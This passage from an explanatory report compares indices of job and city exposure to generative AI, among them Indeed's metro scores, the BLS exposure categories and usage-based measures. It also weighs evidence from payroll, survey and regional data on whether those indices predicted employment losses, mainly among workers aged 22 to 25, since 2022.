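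The index adds usage data and an explicit but shaky link from exposure to employment. But none of the extra steps uses local information, so a city's rank still depends on its mix of jobs.

Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, scored 386 metropolitan areas for exposure to generative AI in August 2026. Its researchers had rated almost 2,900 skills by how much the technology could change the way people use them. They calculated the share of highly exposed skills in each sector, such as software development or caregiving, and averaged those shares over each area's job advertisements for the year to May 2026. San Jose scored highest, at 59, followed by Seattle at 57, Washington at 54, San Francisco at 53 and Austin at 52. Homosassa Springs, Florida, and Gettysburg, Pennsylvania, scored lowest, at about 40.

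Using advertisements instead of employment makes the score more current, because official local job counts lag. But advertisements show whom employers want to hire, and sectors with high turnover make up a larger share of advertisements than of jobs. If San Jose's firms stopped hiring programmers because AI was doing the work, software would also make up a smaller share of local advertisements, and the city's exposure score would fall even as its firms adopted AI.

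The scores are also bunched together. The tenth-highest area, Huntsville in Alabama, scored about 49, and the 376 areas below it fall within about nine points of each other. The ranking can separate San Jose from Gettysburg, but it is little help in comparing two cities in the middle.

Indeed's top five all appear among the eight large cities that Digital Planet lists as losing the biggest shares of jobs. Both rankings also put Lexington Park, Maryland, a small area with a naval air station, near the top. Such agreement is easy to achieve because a regional ranking depends mostly on whether office work scores higher than manual work, as in the example of the two towns at the start. Any index that rates programmers far above cooks and welders will put San Jose near the top, even if its other ratings are poor.

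### How far the indices agree on occupations

The disagreements are much clearer for individual occupations. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared seven indices, four of which are described above (Frey and Osborne, Webb, Felten and Eloundou). The other three used different methods to rate tasks. Brynjolfsson and co-authors asked online workers in 2018 how suitable tasks were for machine learning. Septiandri and co-authors used a language model to compare the text of patents and tasks. Gmyrek and co-authors, at the International Labour Organization (ILO), asked ChatGPT to rate the tasks in the international classification of occupations.

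| Index | Correlation with wages | Two of the highest-rated occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | −0.56 | Data entry keyers, insurance underwriters |
| Brynjolfsson | −0.07 | Concierges, mechanical drafters |
| Webb | +0.27 | Marine engineers, water treatment operators |
| Felten | +0.54 | Genetic counsellors, financial examiners |
| Eloundou | +0.42 | Survey researchers, interpreters and translators |
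| Septiandri | +0.18 | Heart-scan technicians, sound engineering technicians |
| Gmyrek (ILO) | +0.28 | Data entry keyers, word processors and typists |

Only one occupation, data entry keyers, appears in the top five of more than one of the seven lists. This exaggerates the disagreement somewhat, because the top occupations in Webb's index and in Frey and Osborne's are tied, and the choice among them is arbitrary. Still, the two indices in the table that use ChatGPT or GPT-4 to rate tasks place the most exposure in different kinds of jobs. The ILO's top five are all clerical jobs, which are common in back offices all over the country, while the top five from Eloundou and co-authors include writers, translators and public relations specialists, who tend to cluster in big cities.

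The ILO's index also suggests that exposure depends on how rich a country is. Gmyrek and co-authors put 5.5 percent of jobs in rich countries in the group that AI could most easily automate, compared with 0.4 percent in poor countries. In rich countries the share is 8.5 percent for women and 3.9 percent for men, because women hold more of the clerical jobs.

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, reports a correlation of only 0.31 between Webb's and Felten's scores, although both are meant to measure exposure to AI. Schaal's own index, for which three language models rated tasks on features such as how much training data exists, has a correlation of 0.72 with the Eloundou scores, which is fairly strong given how different the rating instructions were.

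The agreement between the two indices is weaker evidence that either is right, because both depend on language models' ratings of the same O\*NET task descriptions, and models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. Schaal found an example of how the ratings can go wrong. Pharmacy technicians ranked among the five most exposed occupations, apparently because one of the three models gave high scores to almost every job with "technician" in its title.

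Schaal also describes the new index as negatively correlated with the older ones by Felten, Brynjolfsson, and Frey and Osborne. The evidence is a regression that includes all of these indices and Eloundou's. A negative coefficient on Felten's score means that it adds nothing positive once Eloundou's is accounted for, and the two scores could still rank most occupations in a similar order.

### Who counts as exposed

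*Who Counts as Exposed?*, from November 2026, is the most useful study of why indices differ because its MIT researchers changed one choice at a time. They had seven openly available language models rate almost 19,000 tasks, then counted the Americans working in occupations with an average exposure above 0.5. They then varied the weight on tasks that a language model could speed up only with additional software or image recognition. Their index has two versions, one of which fits the ratings to records of how people use Claude.

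| Weight on these tasks | Eloundou ratings | MIT index | MIT index fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 23.9 million | 16.8 million |
| 0.5 (the usual choice) | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 46.0 million | 38.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

With the Eloundou ratings, the exposed share of the workforce ranges from about 4 to 57 percent depending only on the weight used. A weight near 0 suits someone who wants to know what a chatbot can do for workers today, while a weight near 1 probably suits someone planning training for the next decade. Most people who quote such figures don't say which weight they used.

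The instructions to the models matter about as much. When the MIT team gave them recent news and research passages, facts about working conditions, and an instruction to judge each task by its slowest part, the count at the usual weight fell from 69.0 million to 39.0 million. The design doesn't show which of the three additions caused the drop.

The version fitted to Claude use also scores some occupations very differently from the Eloundou ratings. It lowers court reporters from 0.96 to 0.21 and paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, and raises market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89 and paralegals from 0.53 to 0.86. The overall order of occupations is still similar, with a rank correlation of 0.92 at the usual weight, but the correlation drops to 0.54 if only direct exposure counts.

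The changes also shift measured exposure toward well-paid workers. In the same version, the share of the lowest-paid fifth of workers who are in exposed occupations falls from 4.7 to 0.5 percent, while the share for the highest-paid fifth rises from 34.2 to 38.4 percent. A map based on these scores would probably put still more of the exposure in cities with many lawyers and financial analysts, though part of that increase would reflect who uses Claude. The researchers recommend the version without the Claude data for describing what AI can do.

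### The official American categories

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics now has its own classification, which combines five of these indices. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, issued in August 2026 with the bureau's employment projections for 2025–35, sorts 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure.

BLS treats the Felten scores, the Eloundou ratings, and an index by Eisfeldt and co-authors as measures of what AI could do. Eisfeldt and co-authors used an older model, GPT-3.5, to apply the Eloundou scheme. The other two sources, from Anthropic and from Tomlinson and colleagues, draw on records of AI use. BLS converts every score into a percentile rank, so 0.9 means that 90 percent of occupations score lower. It then takes the median rank within each of the two sets, and a clustering program uses the two medians to group the occupations.

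Combining the indices hides much of their disagreement. Suppose an occupation ranks at 0.60 in the Eloundou ratings and 0.55 in Eisfeldt's index. If Felten's index ranks it at 0.90, the median of the three is 0.60, and if Felten's index ranks it at 0.20, the median is 0.55. A difference of 0.70 in Felten's rank moves the median by only 0.05, because the other two sources share a method and tend to determine the median together. Anthropic's measure also gives no credit to tasks that the Eloundou ratings class as unexposed, so three of the five sources depend on the same scheme.

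BLS says that its categories do not forecast employment or wages, estimate how likely firms are to adopt AI, or count the workers whom AI will replace. The categories do not separate jobs that AI could take over from jobs where it would help the worker, and the usage records do not show whether people in a given occupation used AI at work. BLS also warns that a low category doesn't mean a job is safe.

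The categories are also relative, so every occupation would keep its rank and category if AI became able to do twice as much of every job. BLS notes that its three capability measures describe AI as it was no later than mid-2023, so the categories would at least partly miss a more recent advance that affected some jobs more than others.

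## Have generative-AI indices predicted employment since 2022?

So far the indices have predicted little besides weak employment for young workers. Between late 2022 and mid-2026, total employment in the American occupations most exposed to generative AI did not clearly fall behind the rest. But among workers in their early twenties, employment fell in those occupations while it grew in others. Economists disagree about how much of that fall AI caused. The indices have also been poor at predicting which white-collar jobs would shrink, and hardly anyone has tested them on states or cities.

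### Workers of all ages

*AI and Jobs: The Final Word*, published in August 2025 by the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, was one of the first broad tests. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) sorted workers in the CPS into five equal groups by Felten's exposure score, which rates occupations by the abilities they require. Between 2022 and early 2025, the unemployment rate rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.94 points in the least exposed. The most exposed workers were also the least likely to leave the labour force, and they moved to less exposed occupations less often than in 2018.

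Eckhardt and Goldschlag repeated the analysis with Webb's patent scores, Eisfeldt's index, and the human and GPT-4 ratings by Eloundou and co-authors. The results were much the same, with two small exceptions. Unemployment rose more among the most exposed workers than among everyone else, by about 0.2 percentage points on the GPT-4 ratings and 0.3 on Eisfeldt's index. Eckhardt and Goldschlag also warn that exposed workers have more education and higher pay, so comparing raw trends can't isolate the effect of AI.

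Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), by Massenkoff and McCrory, scores occupations partly by how people already use AI. A task counts only if Eloundou and co-authors rated it as feasible for a language model and people often use Claude to do it for work. It counts in full if Claude mostly does the task for the user, and half if Claude mostly helps. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes. Suppose a clerk spends 40 percent of the week on tasks that Claude automates, 20 percent on tasks where it assists, and the rest on tasks people never bring to Claude. The clerk's score is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.5.

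Usage is far below capability on this measure. In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could speed up 94 percent of tasks, but Claude usage covers only 33 percent. Computer programmers score highest, at 75 percent, followed by customer service representatives. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks and bartenders, score zero.

For every 10-point increase in an occupation's coverage on Massenkoff and McCrory's measure, the BLS projection of its job growth from 2024 to 2034 is 0.6 points lower. The Eloundou ratings alone show no such link. Massenkoff and McCrory count the link as some validation of their measure, but it is weak validation, because they also say that past BLS projections added little to a simple extension of earlier trends. The measure may agree with the projections only because both pick out occupations that were already growing slowly.

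Massenkoff and McCrory compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers and those with an exposure score of zero. The gap barely changed after ChatGPT's release, but their design could detect only changes of about one percentage point or more, which would be large for a group whose unemployment rate is about 3 percent. Workers aged 22 to 25 became 14 percent less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an exposed occupation, a fall that was barely statistically significant. Massenkoff and McCrory found no such fall among older workers.

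The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) lists similar results from other teams. The Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship between exposure and total employment in the CPS. A follow-up that allowed for differences between exposed and unexposed occupations found none. Johnston and Makridis used data up to 2024 and found that more exposed sectors had gained jobs.

### Young workers

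The best evidence that the scores predict employment comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that use ADP for payroll, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by the Eloundou ratings. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew about 6 percent overall and about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth.

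Among workers aged 22 to 25 the difference is much larger. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of jobs and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs but did not lose or dismiss more of those they had.

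Earlier versions of the study reported gaps of 13 and then 16 percent, but those came from a model that compares jobs within the same firm. The gap on the current measure was already 15 percent in July 2025, and it widened by four points over the next eleven months. The within-firm estimates are now smaller, about 7 percent for the most exposed fifth and 11 percent for the second most exposed fifth, both relative to the least exposed fifth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say these estimates change more than the simple comparison does when they process the data differently.

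ADP's sample also has a larger share of large firms and manufacturers, and a smaller share of shops and restaurants, than the economy as a whole. In the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual household survey, young workers' employment grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap in the ADP data over the same years was 13.2 points.

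Both sources show a gap of more than 20 points in professional, information and financial services. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing 24.5 points faster in the most exposed occupations, while ADP shows it growing 7.4 points more slowly. The Census Bureau changed its survey weights in 2024, which explains some of the difference, but unweighted counts still give a gap of only 4.7 points. The 19 percent figure therefore probably overstates the national gap.

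Government records also show a fall in young people's employment. Tucker (2026), in the Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired*, grouped workers by industry and state. Employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent over ten quarters in the most exposed fifth of these groups and was stable in less exposed industries. Hiring dropped as soon as ChatGPT came out, which makes it less likely that AI was already replacing workers. Even in early 2024, only about 5 percent of American businesses used AI to produce goods or services, according to Eckhardt and Goldschlag. Employers may have hired less in anticipation of AI, but something else may also have reduced hiring at the same time.

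How people use AI also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records to separate occupations where Claude mostly does tasks for people from those where it mostly assists them. With both kinds of use in the same equation, each standard-deviation increase in automation was associated with about 10 percent less employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25, while more assistance was not associated with a fall. Ordinary exposure scores miss this difference because they treat both kinds of use alike.

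### A score that changes with the technology

Most indices give each occupation one score, often from 2023 or earlier. Dominski, Boes and Lee, in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025, revised in November 2026), scored each occupation at four stages: before generative AI, then with chatbots, reasoning models and AI agents. They split O\*NET's tasks into about 99,000 subtasks and had three language models answer three questions about each one. The answers give the percentage of time AI could save (A), the percentage of the task it could finish alone (B), and the percentage where a person keeps the advantage (C):

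task exposure = (A + B + (100 − C)) ÷ 3

A task with values of 60, 40 and 30 scores (60 + 40 + (100 − 30)) ÷ 3, or about 57. The average occupation's score rose from 12 at the first stage to 45 at the last. Computer programmers' scores rose by 65 points and dishwashers' by 9.

Dominski and colleagues then compared CPS employment in the first half of 2023 with the first half of 2026, adjusting for the age, sex, race, education and region of each occupation's workforce. An exposure increase that was one standard deviation larger, or about 12 points, went with 1.9 percent less employment growth, but the standard error is 1.45, so the true figure could be zero. For workers under 30, the fall was about 8 percent, more than four times its standard error, and about 10 percent for those without a degree. The number of graduates aged 30 to 49 in the same occupations rose by more than 4 percent.

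The result doesn't depend on the new score. Dominski and colleagues also found falls among workers under 30 with two older scores, about 10 percent with Eloundou's and 9 percent with Felten's. Those scores predate most of the outcomes, so these results are closer to real forecasts.

Computing and mathematical occupations, whose exposure rose the most, contribute only 2 percent of the estimated decline in employment of young workers. Customer service representatives contribute about a quarter. Around two-fifths comes from occupations with a small increase in exposure, such as nursing, where employment of young workers held up or grew, so the estimate partly reflects strong hiring by hospitals.

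The timing of the fall is also less certain than the headline result. The fall was about 3 percent over the three years ending in the last quarter of 2025, and about 8 percent over the three years ending one quarter later. AI agents were spreading around then. But the government shutdown cancelled the October 2025 survey, and each estimate has a standard error of nearly three percentage points, so much of the difference could be noise.

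In *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure* (2026), Atkinson and Yamco of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas likewise linked exposure to falling employment only among younger workers. They concluded that the effect on total unemployment had been slight.

### Which white-collar jobs shrank

In August 2026 the economist Gad Levanon argued in a newsletter that the scores had identified the wrong jobs. He used OEWS data, which count each occupation within each industry, to remove the effect of growing and shrinking industries. If insurance clerks decline by 4 percent a year while the typical job in insurance declines by 1 percent, the clerks' industry-adjusted decline is about 3 percent a year. Repeating this across industries gives each occupation an industry-adjusted growth rate relative to the average job.

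| Occupation or group | 2015–19, % a year | 2023–25, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | +3.2 | −4.2 |
| Information and record clerks | +0.8 | −4.4 |
| Art and design workers | +2.8 | −2.7 |
| Human resources specialists | +6.6 | +1.6 |
| Secretaries | −2.5 | +0.9 |
| Lawyers | +1.8 | +2.5 |
| Engineers | +1.6 | +2.9 |
| Operations specialties managers | +4.7 | +5.5 |

Levanon then compared employment growth in 2023–25 with two exposure scores across 29 white-collar groups. The correlation was +0.28 for Felten's score and +0.05 for Eloundou's; it would have been clearly negative if high scores meant job losses. Managers, analysts and lawyers have high scores, and their numbers mostly grew. Clerical employment shrank by about 5 percent a year, with or without the industry adjustment.

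Levanon's explanation is that the scores count how many tasks AI could affect and ignore the work that remains. Suppose AI can do 60 percent of a records clerk's tasks and 60 percent of a manager's. The clerk's remaining tasks may not add up to a job, while the manager still has to make decisions, persuade people and answer for the results. O\*NET lists judgment, but the scores treat it as another task AI might do. Accountability belongs to the position, so no task list includes it. Levanon instead proposes "codifiability", or how completely a job's output can be specified and checked without human judgment. Translators are highly skilled, but their work is codifiable, and their numbers fell.

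The argument is plausible, but it rests on a test of only 29 groups. At that size, a correlation of 0.28 has a 95 percent range of about −0.1 to +0.6, and one of 0.05 has a range of about −0.3 to +0.4. The data rule out a strong negative link for either score, but they don't show that Felten's score did worse than Eloundou's. Levanon also left out manual jobs and occupations found mostly in one industry, including most in health and education. The industry-adjusted figures cover about 46 percent of employment.

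The dates are also a problem because OEWS pools three years of data. The 2023 figures reach back to 2020 and the 2025 figures contain only a little data from 2025, so the change "from 2023 to 2025" partly compares pandemic staffing with later staffing. Companies that hired too many customer service staff in 2021 and then cut back would produce the same numbers. Levanon replies that a general slowdown doesn't explain why the more codifiable job in a family was hit and the other was not, as with computer programmers and software developers. That is a fair point, although Levanon acknowledges that part of the programmers' decline comes from changes in job title.

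Codifiability also has no published score from before 2022, so Levanon had to judge which jobs were codifiable after seeing which ones shrank. To explain why the number of secretaries recovered, Levanon had to add that earlier software had already removed their codifiable tasks. But others can check Levanon's forecast that the numbers of claims adjusters, compensation and benefits specialists, and cost estimators will start declining within two to three years.

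The studies by Levanon and by Dominski and colleagues agree more than they seem to. Both found employment losses in clerical and customer service work, not in the technical jobs with the highest scores. Levanon's correlations cover all ages and don't adjust for education, and Felten's score is higher for well-paid occupations, which were growing anyway. Dominski and colleagues compare occupations with similar workforces, and after that adjustment Felten's score does predict a fall in employment among young workers.

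Usage-based scores rank programmers and customer service representatives at the top, which is closer to what Levanon found. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, tested Anthropic's score on 686 occupations in OEWS. Between May 2022 and May 2025, each standard deviation increase in the score was associated with 2.7 percent less employment growth. But higher-scoring occupations had also grown 1.6 percent less per standard deviation in 2016–19, though that figure could be chance. When Meng and Chen compared occupations only within the same broad group, the recent gap shrank to 0.7 percent, indistinguishable from zero. Most of the gap was therefore between broad groups, such as office work and health care, and extending earlier trends might have predicted more than half of it.

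Parker's *AI Job Losses Show Up in Federal Data*, on the news site JBizNews, reported that employment in 18 occupations that BLS had identified as highly exposed fell by 0.2 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8 percent. That one-point gap is weak support for the headline because it covers a single year, with no comparison to earlier years.

### Did the decline start before ChatGPT?

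Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) object, in the words of their title, that *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. According to a summary by Nemecek, unemployment risk in exposed occupations had already risen by ChatGPT's launch, and in most states it then levelled off. The researchers also examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles and found that graduates of 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier classes to enter exposed jobs, and that those who did took longer to find them.

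Brynjolfsson and colleagues see an earlier movement in their own data but interpret it differently. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, because office jobs survived the lockdowns better. It then fell by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the pandemic gain, returning the gap to roughly its earlier level by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards. If the fall were only the end of a pandemic boom, it should have stopped at the old level, but it continued for more than three years.

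That reply answers one version of the objection, but it doesn't rule out a different cause that began in 2021 or 2022 and continued. The obvious candidate is interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began raising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes the link between AI exposure and sensitivity to the wider economy as a central concern in this research.

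In tests so far, interest rates appear to have played a limited role. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used estimates of how strongly each occupation's employment responds to rates, and found that exposed occupations respond less than others because construction and similar work responds most. But those estimates predate 2020 and mainly reflect goods-producing industries, so they may miss the effect of the 2022 rate increases on office work. Tucker estimated that monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the fall in employment among young workers through mid-2025. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked.

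Other adjustments matter more. The table shows two estimates of the decline among young workers. The first compares the most and least exposed fifths for ages 22 to 25, and the second gives the decline among under-30s for each standard-deviation increase in exposure.

| Adjustment | Brynjolfsson and colleagues (points) | Dominski and colleagues (percent, approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | −17.9 | −8.2 |
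| Interest-rate sensitivity | −17.8 | |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 | already in main estimate |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −4.7 |
| Industry mix | | −6.6 |
| Interest rates, graduates and remote work together | −8.0 | |

Adjusting for education halves the payroll estimate, and with all three adjustments it is no longer distinguishable from zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that adjusting for education may remove some of AI's effect. Schools teach the written-down knowledge that language models handle best, so education may be the reason AI affects these jobs. If the pandemic harmed graduates' skills or otherwise hurt their prospects, the smaller estimate is better. The researchers can't separate these two explanations with their data.

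Remote work is the other serious alternative explanation. Training beginners is harder when colleagues are at home, which could discourage firms from hiring young people into office jobs. Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that the effect of AI exposure drops to about zero once they account for remote work. Dominski and colleagues found that at least half of the effect remains in the CPS, though the estimate is less precise.

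A general shortage of openings would also hurt first-time job seekers the most. In *Class of 2026* (2026), the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, blames this shortage for much of the weak job market for young graduates. The shortage alone doesn't explain why exposed occupations did worse than others. But Meng and Chen report that young workers in exposed jobs fell behind by similar amounts around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before generative AI. This finding may be the hardest to reconcile with the AI explanation, because it suggests that employers cut entry-level office hiring first whenever they are cautious.

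### What a finding of no effect can rule out

Most of the tests on workers of all ages found no clear effect. Whether that is evidence against job losses depends on how large a loss the data could have detected, which Meng and Chen tried to work out.

They start with use. American workers spent between 4.1 and 6.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, and said it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 percent. If employers had turned every saved hour into fewer jobs, a case Meng and Chen call full conversion, the national loss would still have been only about 2 percent. The loss would be larger in exposed occupations, and they model it as:

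change in log employment = −q × (share of the occupation's work time done with AI)

In this formula, q is how strongly employment responds to AI use. Over the years studied, an hour of AI use saved about 0.36 hours of work, so q would be 0.36 if all the time saved led to lower employment. Employment would then fall by about 7 percent in an occupation where people use AI for 20 percent of their working time.

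Meng and Chen then re-estimated the Budget Lab's comparison using CPS data from early 2022 to early 2026. Employment in the exposed occupations grew 1.3 percent more than in the comparison group, but the 95 percent range runs from about −5 to +8 percent. The lower end corresponds to a q of 0.39. For the occupation with 20 percent AI use, the data therefore rule out only employment falls larger than about 7.5 percent, so the 7 percent fall implied by full conversion remains possible.

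The margin is so narrow that small choices in the calculation can change the result. One version excluded full conversion when Meng and Chen ran 499 random simulations, but not when they increased the number to almost 2 million. A second comparison, modelled on a study by Bharat Chandar, has a limit of 0.45 against a benchmark of 0.35. For the OEWS data to exclude full conversion, the standard error would have to fall by 51 to 64 percent.

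These bounds rely on the strong assumptions that every occupation responds to AI use in the same way and that people accurately report the time AI saves them. If displaced workers move into less exposed occupations, the gap between the groups exaggerates the loss. Meng and Chen also chose several details after seeing the results. Their general point doesn't depend on the exact numbers, though. AI did so little of the work that even the worst case would have produced a loss about as small as the surveys can detect.

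The same caution applies to Dominski and colleagues' total. Their most and least exposed quarters of occupations differ by about 2.6 standard deviations in exposure. Scaled to that gap, their estimate implies about 5 percent less growth in the most exposed quarter than in the least exposed, with a range from about 12 percent less to 2 or 3 percent more. That range is consistent with no effect or a worrying one. It does exclude the collapse that some headlines described, since a fall of 20 or 30 percent would be well outside it.

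Danish data are more informative because researchers can compare workplaces that encourage AI use with those that don't. Humlum and Vestergaard found that the decline in young workers was not concentrated in the workplaces that encourage AI use. From this, Meng and Chen calculate that the loss of young workers' jobs was at most about a third of the time that AI saved, if the savings are similar for all users.

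### Tests by state and region

Very few studies have compared places since 2022, and apparently nobody has tested a published ranking of metropolitan areas against later employment. The closest evidence is a breakdown of the ADP results by the four Census Bureau regions. The table covers workers aged 22 to 25 from November 2022 to June 2026.

| Region | Employment in the most exposed fifth | Gap with the least exposed fifth (standard error) |
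|---|---|---|
| West | −21% | −25.6 points (4.2) |
| Northeast | −13% | −25.4 points (5.4) |
| South | −7% | −15.7 points (4.7) |
| Midwest | −9% | −13.9 points (5.3) |

Young workers in exposed jobs fell behind in every region, and by more in the West and Northeast, which include cities that maps of generative-AI exposure rate as highly exposed, such as San Jose, San Francisco and New York. The differences between regions are uncertain, since even the largest, between the West and the Midwest, is only about 1.7 times its standard error if the estimates are independent. Regional figures also hide most of the differences between cities that a city ranking is meant to show. The West, for example, includes both San Jose and Las Vegas.

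Brynjolfsson and colleagues also grouped states by how much their residents use Claude relative to the size of the labour force. Employment among the most exposed young workers fell by about 19 percent in the states with the highest use, and fell least in those with the lowest. This pattern would be expected if adoption caused the losses, but high-use states also have more technology firms, which were cutting back after their pandemic expansion. The national result holds when technology firms are excluded, but the study doesn't repeat that check by state.

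Tucker's comparison also uses differences between states, but it was designed to measure exposure by industry and doesn't rank the states. The California Policy Lab (2026) tracks unemployment claims by previous occupation. Its statewide data up to May 2026 show no rise in claims from exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that the same project found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed college-educated workers.

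Benefit claims are a poor measure of the problem that the payroll data show. Equitable Growth, a Washington research group, notes that in some years most unemployed people did not apply for benefits. Graduates who never get a first job normally cannot claim them. Claims in California could therefore have stayed flat even if hiring fell sharply.

Dominski and colleagues cite four national studies from Europe, none of which tests whether exposed regions did worse than others. Three used administrative records from the Nordic countries and found little effect on young workers, while the fourth found a sizable fall in exposed occupations in the United Kingdom. Stronger job protection might explain part of the Nordic result, but it should slow dismissals more than hiring, and the American gap comes from hiring.

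As with the older city rankings, the expected effect is small. If the most and least exposed cities differed by half a standard deviation on Dominski and colleagues' scale, and each occupation followed its national pattern, total employment would grow about 0.9 points less over three years in the more exposed city, and employment of people under 30 about 4 points less. Ordinary differences in city growth would hide the gap in total employment, but the gap for young people might be visible. The Census Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which Tucker used, also count workers by age for counties and metropolitan areas. These data could show whether young people's employment has fallen furthest behind its earlier trend in San Jose and Washington, as the 2025 and 2026 maps would imply.
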